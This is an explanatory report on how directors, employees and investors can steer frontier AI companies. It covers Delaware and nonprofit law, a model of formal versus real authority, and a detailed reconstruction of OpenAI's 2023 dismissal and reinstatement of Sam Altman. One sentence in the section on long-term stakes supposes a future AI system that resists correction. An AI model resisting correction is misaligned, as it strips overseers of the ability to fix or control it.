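# Boards, Employees and Investors as Levers over Frontier AI Decisions

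## How can directors, employees and investors influence an AI company?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Its chief executive and senior managers make most of the decisions, but directors, employees and investors can sometimes change them. Directors sit on the board, which appoints the chief executive. Employees build the models, and can object or leave. Investors supply money and, in some cases, computing power.

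Some of this influence comes from formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, such as a board's right to dismiss the chief executive. Leverage is broader and means the ability to change what a company does, with or without such a right. Engineers who threaten to resign have no vote on the company's plans, but managers may still give way. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, offered what they believed was the first survey of how corporations govern AI. They call management perhaps the most important actor. Workers decide many design details themselves, but on larger questions workers and investors mostly have to persuade or pressure the people in charge.

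### What a board may do, and for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses through Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a company's affairs or directs the people who do, unless the charter (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives among the board's powers. Some major transactions, such as mergers, also need shareholders' consent. Unless the charter or bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more, a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can act for the board, so a handful of people can remove the head of a very large company. Shareholders influence the board mainly through their power to remove directors, which the owners of a majority of the voting shares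 can usually do with or without a reason.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary Delaware company, these are duties of loyalty and care towards the corporation and its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with due care and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. A board could therefore delay a product on safety grounds with little fear of a lawsuit, but it would have to justify the delay as good for stockholders in the end.

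A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the corporation and its charitable beneficiaries, according to the California *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, and must keep the organisation to its charitable mission. Because beneficiaries as broad as "the public" can hardly sue, the Attorney General can go to court for them when directors breach their duties or when a charity departs from its purpose. The charity's own directors, officers and members can also sue, as can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets.

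A public benefit corporation lies between the two. California uses the name for charitable nonprofits, but Delaware uses it for a kind of for-profit company, which is the relevant meaning for OpenAI's business and for Anthropic. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The duty is weaker than it sounds, because directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation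 of $350 billion, the figure in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), stockholders would need $7 billion of stock to sue a private company, compared with $2 million if it were listed.

A court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in a case that Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues describe in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A privately held public benefit corporation that was short of capital borrowed from two existing investors, who could convert the loan into shares and so raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must get stockholders the best value reasonably available. The judge held that this cannot be the directors' sole aim in a public benefit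 corporation, and dismissed the claims. The ruling gives directors wide room to put a mission ahead of the highest price but does not require them to.

### Share classes, vested equity and tender offers

Shareholders' voting power can differ from the fraction of the company they own. A Delaware charter can create several classes of stock and give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic uses this kind of arrangement to let a trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company, choose most of the board. Companies with dual-class shares give some shares more votes than others, which has let the founders of Alphabet (Google's parent) and of Facebook keep a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares.

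Employees of frontier developers take part of their pay in equity, either as shares or as rights to a share of profits. The equity vests, meaning it becomes theirs, after a set period of service, but there is no open market in which to sell it while the company stays private. Employees usually sell through a tender offer instead. Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* explains that the company or outside investors offer to buy shares at a fixed price, and eligible holders have a limited time to accept. Offers generally had to stay open for at least 20 business days until April 2026, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed 10 for certain offers, according to Cooley's *Who's Got That Kind of Time?* (2026). Outlook Business, in *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, reported that outside investors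 would buy the shares in Anthropic's 2026 offer, worth $5–6 billion, and that current and former staff with at least a year's service could sell.

Such sales affect employees' leverage by changing their interests. Employees whose wealth is in unsold shares stand to lose a great deal if a crisis scares off buyers, so they have good reason to want it over quickly. Once they have sold, they can afford to resign.

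### Formal and real authority

People who have the right to make a decision often do not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses an economic model to explain why. A principal, such as a board, has formal authority, and an agent, such as management, proposes projects. Neither knows at first what any project is worth, and finding out takes effort. If the board is informed, it picks the project it likes best. If it is not, it approves whatever an informed management proposes, because choosing blindly could end much worse. Management then has "real authority", meaning effective control over the decision.

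Let E be the probability that the board becomes informed, and e the probability that management does. The board gets its preferred project with probability E, and management gets its own with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose, for illustration, that the board understands one proposal in five and management nine in ten. Then the board gets its way 20% of the time and management 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. How much the board loses when management decides depends on how closely their aims agree. If the board's favourite project is worth B to it, management's favourite is worth α × B to the board on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. Ignoring the effort of gathering information, the board's expected value is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

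In this model, several conditions shift real authority from superiors to their subordinates. An overloaded superior learns less about each matter, an urgent decision leaves no time to investigate, and intervening is harder when several superiors must agree to it. All three conditions are common at a company that releases new AI models every few months and has part-time directors.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, for example, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt a release. In practice, its authority will depend on what it learns about a model, and how early, from the people whose work it is checking.

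The model assumes that management's favourite project always gives the board some benefit, but a board that fears a release could do serious harm might do better to refuse whenever it is poorly informed. The model also attributes loss of control to missing information, but a well-informed board can still lose control because it depends on people who are free to leave. OpenAI's directors had full authority to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, but they reversed the decision within five days under pressure from staff and investors.

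### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of that second kind of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation who dislike its course can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving fewer people to press the complaint. Google employees used voice in 2018, when more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military programme to analyse drone video with AI. An example of exit is the group of researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

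Cihon and colleagues found that the ways of voicing concerns that require the most commitment from employees, and expose them most to reprisal, tend to have the greatest effect. They also linked employees' influence to the scarcity of AI specialists, who were hard to replace in 2021, and warned that this influence could fade if the labour market changed.

Investors can raise concerns with management, vote on shareholder proposals (resolutions at the annual meeting, usually advisory), try to replace the board, sue, or sell their shares. They rarely try to replace the board because it costs so much. Activist investors ran 205 campaigns across all industries in 2019 and won 76 board seats. Selling shares is also harder in a private company. Refusing to invest in the next funding round may be the more powerful form of exit there, because frontier developers need so much capital.

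### The decisions at stake

Directors, employees and investors may try to influence what an AI company trains and with which safeguards, and whether it releases a finished model, holds it back or pauses work on it. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 because it worried about misuse. They may also try to influence whether a company takes military contracts, spends money on elections and lobbying, or changes its legal form. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that this left the nonprofit in control of the for-profit, with a stake worth about $130 billion.

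The law requires a merger to go to the board and usually to the shareholders, but it may not require either to vote on the release of a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that expressly reserves that decision for the board.

People concerned with the future over centuries or more care who can change an AI company's decisions, because some of those decisions may be hard to undo. A company cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A future system that resisted correction, or that let a small group entrench its power, could constrain people who had no say in building it. Changes to a company's legal structure can also be hard to reverse, because whoever gained votes would have to agree to give them up. If companies make such decisions before governments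 act, a few directors, employees or investors might affect what happens for a very long time. This argument assumes that restraint at one company would change the outcome, not just which company reaches it first.

### When a lever has worked

Pressure from directors, employees or investors worked if the company changed a decision after the pressure began and would probably have decided otherwise without it. This test is useful because campaigners often claim victories and companies often deny that pressure influenced them.

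It is hard to establish that employees or shareholders caused a company to change a decision. In 2018 hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, but management continued the sales. Shareholders put forward resolutions on the subject in 2019 and 2020. Amazon tried to keep them from a vote, but the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped it from doing so, and both resolutions failed. In 2020, amid the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police, IBM announced that it would no longer sell the technology to police forces, and Amazon and Microsoft followed shortly afterwards. The protests and IBM's announcement could each have influenced Amazon, although Cihon and colleagues allow that each company might have acted even without the others' example. Earlier pressure from employees and shareholders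 may have made Amazon's decision more likely, but the case does not establish that it did.

Observers can also underestimate the influence of investors and employees. Research on environmental and social proposals has found that shareholder resolutions that fail can still lead a company to improve. People at AI companies told Cihon and colleagues that staff commonly raise ethical concerns in project meetings, where hardly anyone documents them. The public record probably leans towards large, visible campaigns.

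Levers also differ in the kind of power they give. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release, but that power doesn't let it decide what the company builds instead. OpenAI's nonprofit can replace any director of the for-profit company, which gives it broader influence but is poorly suited to a dispute about one model. Setting the company's direction requires steady control of budgets, hiring and research plans, which normally stays with management.

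Directors, employees and investors can use their powers to push an AI company towards speed as well as caution. Investors can demand faster releases, employees can rally behind a chief executive who promises growth, and a board can dismiss a leader for moving too slowly. In the first Delaware case on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, the stockholders complained mainly about money and did not ask for more public benefit.

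## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and a co-founder. By the next Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Several participants have since testified about those days in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, another co-founder, accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI early on, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The case went to trial in April and May 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman.

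### Four votes out of six

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI's "capped-profit" company through an intermediate company. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, held stakes in the capped-profit company. The cap limited how much investors could earn, and any profit above the cap was due to the nonprofit. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all the organisation's activities and noted that the independent directors held no equity. Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

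Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

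The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023. Their departures reduced it from nine members to six and the votes needed for a majority from five to four, so the independent directors could act if Sutskever joined them.

In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy posted by a LessWrong user). The three departed directors might not all have protected Altman. When Zilis, one of the three, was asked at the trial whether she had raised concerns about him internally, she said there had been "a couple of instances", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI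 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

### The complaints against Altman

The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no examples.

Newsday (2026) reported Toner's testimony that a starting point was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns. After several discussions, the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots, a request Sutskever recalled most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He sent the first memo only to the independent directors, by a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought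 Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he learned of them. Sutskever told the lawyers that he thought dismissal was the appropriate response.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did little to check what she told him. The memo included a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman had once led, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. The memo included suggested interviewees for the directors, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had interviewed them. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in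 such matters.

At the trial Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reported that he testified to spending about a year gathering evidence for the directors. At the time of his deposition he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose value had risen since he left the company in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests might have led him to play down his criticisms of Altman, so his confirmation that he made them carries more weight.

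Murati's complaints began before the memo. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman. In it she complained of constant panic, changing priorities and criticism that reached her through other people. In her recorded trial testimony, she accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and of sometimes deceiving her and others. But she called her concerns "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

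McCauley told the court that the directors had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the worries that senior leaders were bringing to the board (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She described repeated crises that she blamed on his behaviour, and a culture in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. The nonprofit's control of the business depended on management keeping the board informed, and she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner similarly testified to a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Field recounts that her list also included manipulation of the board's own processes.

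In May 2024, in what Hetzner (2024) called her first extensive remarks on the events, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Zilis supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT release at the trial, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release in 2022 without any communication with directors.

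Another example was GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had said the model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a senior executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the matter. But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. Toner testified that the review methods were becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

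In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her removal. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### Altman's denial and the WilmerHale review

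According to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*, when Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he was "completely trustworthy" and raised earlier witnesses' descriptions of him as untruthful. Altman disagreed with those witnesses and testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the only formal inquiry into the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous board caused the dismissal, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The directors had expected their decision to ease management problems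 inside the company and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI.

The law firm was more critical of the directors' process. It said they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. In the deposition, Sutskever similarly called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters.

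WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it is not obliged to. The second finding did not clear Altman of misleading the board, and the published summary contains no ruling on the individual accusations. The committee that supervised the review consisted of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

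The role of safety in the dismissal is still disputed. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous claims, first made to Bloomberg, that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit public harm. WilmerHale ruled out product safety, security and the pace of development as reasons for the decision. McCauley, by contrast, linked her doubts about the board's oversight to the rising stakes for AI safety. The former directors mainly complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and they needed reliable information about safety, among other subjects. This partly reconciles the accounts, because dismissing him for that reason is different from dismissing him over a particular model they judged too dangerous.

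### Friday 17 November: the announcement

The four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field. They told Altman by video call at about noon Pacific time on Friday, with only minutes' notice. Sutskever then told Brockman, and the board published an announcement expressing the "utmost confidence" in Murati. The directors removed Brockman as chairman and from the board, but expected him to stay at the company and report to the new chief executive.

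Brockman resigned that evening. Gizmodo (2023) quoted his message to staff: "based on today's news, I quit." SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that director of research Jakub Pachocki and researchers Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor also left.

Sutskever testified that he had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal. McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

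The directors had also counted on Murati. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" once Altman had gone, and showed no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had given the board evidence against Altman, but if her testimony is right, she never wanted him dismissed, and the directors may have misjudged her from the start.

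### The weekend: failed talks and a call with Anthropic

By Saturday the board was discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but had let a deadline pass. Microsoft and several venture capital firms wanted him back. Altman later texted Murati asking why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which supports the report that the directors had at least considered reinstating him. But he was a party to the negotiations, and his message does not show what terms they had offered.

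At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner replied, in even more direct words, that it would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit with that purpose need not preserve a company that works against it. Sutskever accepted that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission in "hypothetical extreme circumstances", but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the directors' aim in dismissing Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (reported in Fortune, 2023). She also accused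 the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her restore him.

The directors considered a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever testified that a proposal emerged on Saturday or Sunday under which Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the discussions ended very soon. He opposed the merger, but remembered the other directors being "a lot more supportive", especially Toner.

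In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied having made the call happen and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' views. Sutskever had testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. They agree that a call took place, but it is unclear from their accounts who arranged it and how seriously the rest of the board took the idea.

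On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to what Altman called "a configuration", but Altman and Nadella told him it would not work. The directors then issued a statement that they stood by their decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

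The board was meanwhile looking for someone to replace Murati. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down before Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, accepted. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She said the directors had taken her through all their reasons and wanted a new chief executive that night, whom she called a "rando twitch guy". Field puts this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning. It probably happened earlier by California time, because Microsoft's response to Shear's appointment was public soon after midnight, and Murati was still breaking the news of Shear to Altman.

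### Monday 20 November: Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's reversal

Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, together with colleagues. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) lists its report of the announcement at 12:17am Pacific time. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* named Pachocki, Madry and Sidor as part of the team's initial leadership. But Altman and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI if the directors who had removed them resigned, according to Fortune (2023).

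PYMNTS reported that Shear promised to investigate the board's handling of the dismissal, which he believed had "seriously damaged our trust". His appointment did not calm the staff. At 6:49am The Information reported that employees were threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and that Sutskever had signed their letter.

Sutskever told staff that Altman would not be coming back, according to Maginative. The next day he posted a public apology, which Black Enterprise (2023) reproduced in full. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, had never intended to harm OpenAI, and would do everything he could "to reunite the company". Musk's lawyer later asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. Sutskever said he had not.

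Murati had already told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, early that morning that the employees were close to getting the board to resign, citing Sutskever's signature. Sutskever's change of side left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. They were still a majority of the four remaining directors, so they could have kept Altman out if they had been willing to accept the consequences.

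### What the employees demanded

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* published the employees' letter to the board. The signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company and of jeopardising OpenAI's work by the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They also cited the remark that OpenAI's destruction "would be consistent with the mission".

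They made three demands:

- All the current directors were to resign.
- The board was to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd".
- The board was to reinstate Altman and Brockman.

The signatories warned that if the board refused, they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for every OpenAI employee. A later sentence was firmer: "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". The wording did not bind any signatory to leave. Fortune noted that Microsoft had not publicly commented on hiring the whole workforce. Altman later wrote that Microsoft's executives had been "ready to welcome all of us".

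The signatories also complained that the directors had never provided "any written evidence" for their allegations, despite many requests, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The complaint was fair for most employees, since the board had published only its brief statements. But the directors had explained their reasons to Murati, the first to sign, and she had supplied much of the evidence herself.

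It is unclear who organised the letter. Murati called it "our petition" in her message to Scott. Altman knew about it before it went out and asked her whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Fortune (2023) reported that a venture capital firm was understood to have helped draft the letter, but named neither the firm nor a source.

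The number of signatures rose through Monday, and news outlets reported it at different points. Neowin reported nearly 500 of more than 700 employees, and Fortune reported more than 500 of about 700. The figure was more than 500 of roughly 770 in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. A published copy carried 599 signatures when Silicon Republic (2023) reported on it. For the same Monday, Maginative reported more than 737 of 770, and South China Morning Post reported more than 700 of roughly 770 in *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

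The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the most precise late figure, 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday. Another count that day, attributed to Axios, was 745 out of 770. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725", which may have been an older tally. Field, writing in 2026, gave more than 750 and dated it only to within days of the dismissal. The exact total is uncertain, but all the later counts are at least 90% of the workforce.

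Not every employee who signed did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to a trial report republished by SarkariForms, she said she had understood Altman's return at the time as "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

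### Tuesday and Wednesday: the settlement

The three directors were still refusing to resign on Tuesday 21 November, when The Irish Times reported on an internal memo about "intense discussions" to unify the company. That night they reached an agreement with Altman. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review dates the decision to rehire him and Brockman to 21 November. Altman's return was public by 22 November.

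Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his seat on the board. Altman also agreed to the investigation that WilmerHale later carried out.

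The employees got the main thing they had asked for, but one of the directors they wanted to remove stayed, and only one of the two people they had suggested joined the board. The directors kept Altman off the board for the time being and secured an inquiry into what had happened.

The following week OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Murati returned as chief technology officer, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Pachocki, Sidor and Madry had come back. Altman told employees that "we didn't lose a single employee", so the mass resignation never took place. He thanked Toner and McCauley for helping to reach the settlement, and wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever, whose future role at OpenAI was still under discussion.

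After the WilmerHale review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. By then, only D'Angelo remained of the four members who had dismissed him.

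## Why did the board have to reverse its decision?

Neither employees nor investors had the legal power to make OpenAI's directors take Sam Altman back. Even after Ilya Sutskever changed sides, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner held three of the four remaining votes. They gave in because refusing had come to look worse than reinstating him. There are four main explanations for this: employees could leave en masse, a pending share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the directors had prepared and explained their decision badly.

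The timing helps test all four explanations. The directors rejected Altman's terms on Sunday, before Microsoft announced its offer, and still refused to resign on Monday, when nearly the whole staff had signed the letter. They settled on Tuesday night and won some concessions, including an inquiry. A good explanation has to account for the delay and the concessions as well as Altman's return.

### The threat to leave

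An AI company needs people who know how to train its next model, and it would struggle to replace most of them at once. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the threat of losing skilled staff ended the dispute. Sutskever's behaviour fits this. He had wanted Altman dismissed, but he told the jury that he later signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction (Fortune, 2026).

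The number of signatures did not immediately persuade the other three directors, who had some reason to doubt the threat. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that a former employee described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". That person had already left OpenAI and was relying on contact with people still there. Altman came back, so it never became clear how many employees would have left.

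The employees' threat to leave could still influence the board even if it wasn't certain they would follow through. For a board with a charitable mission, where they would go mattered as much as how many would leave. Toner had argued that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission, a position that is easiest to defend if the work stops or moves somewhere safer. If the same researchers resumed the same work at Microsoft, the nonprofit would lose control of the technology without slowing it down. This was probably the best reason for a mission-minded director to settle, and it depended on Microsoft's willingness to hire the staff as well as their willingness to leave.

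### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees had a tender offer for their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The buyers were Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, and possibly others. Fortune reported that the offer was due to end in early December and that the buyers had not yet sent the money. It considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was going ahead with the deal on the assumption that it could get him back. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated at the time that the sale would have valued key employees' profit units at $10 million or more.

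If money moved the staff, we would expect some who thought little of Altman to have signed anyway. At least one employee seems to have reasoned that way. Quoted by DailyAI, the employee called Altman "not the best CEO" but pointed to the "millions and millions of dollars and equity" at stake.

The financial explanation fits the first resignations less well. Greg Brockman and three researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Sutskever, who also had equity, denied worrying about losing it. If employees had carried out their threat to leave, the share sale would also have ended, so money explains why they would sign the letter better than why they would leave. It is also hard to test whether employees with more to sell were more likely to sign, because about 97% of the workforce signed, leaving almost no non-signers for comparison. The evidence for the financial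 explanation is a very large incentive and a few anonymous remarks. After Altman's return, The Information reported that the sale would continue.

### Loyalty, confusion and pressure to sign

There is also evidence that many employees sincerely wanted Altman back. Hundreds posted heart symbols online in support of his return, and many posted the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people", according to Field. Public support for a boss who may return is weak evidence of private opinion. An email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott sent to colleagues that weekend is stronger evidence. In the email, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". Scott may have heard this from Altman or Brockman, who had reason to exaggerate, but he was writing privately.

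Others were confused. At an all-staff meeting that Friday, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript described by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. Toner said in 2024 that employees heard the only possible outcomes were Altman's return with a new board or the destruction of the company. Someone who believed that could sign the letter without having a view on whether Altman had misled the directors.

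Some employees felt pressed to sign, according to Wccftech's summary of interviews with staff, and Toner has said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The pressure would have grown as more people signed. Once 747 of 770 employees had done so, a returning chief executive could have worked out who the other 23 were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, refused to sign, and OpenAI later dismissed him. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relates his account of the dismissal but warns that it is only his side. The last hundred or so signatures are therefore much weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman than the first hundred.

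### Microsoft's bargaining position

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, called Satya Nadella and Scott with the news only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the legal papers ready to create a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and the company could file them when the state office opened on Monday. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity.

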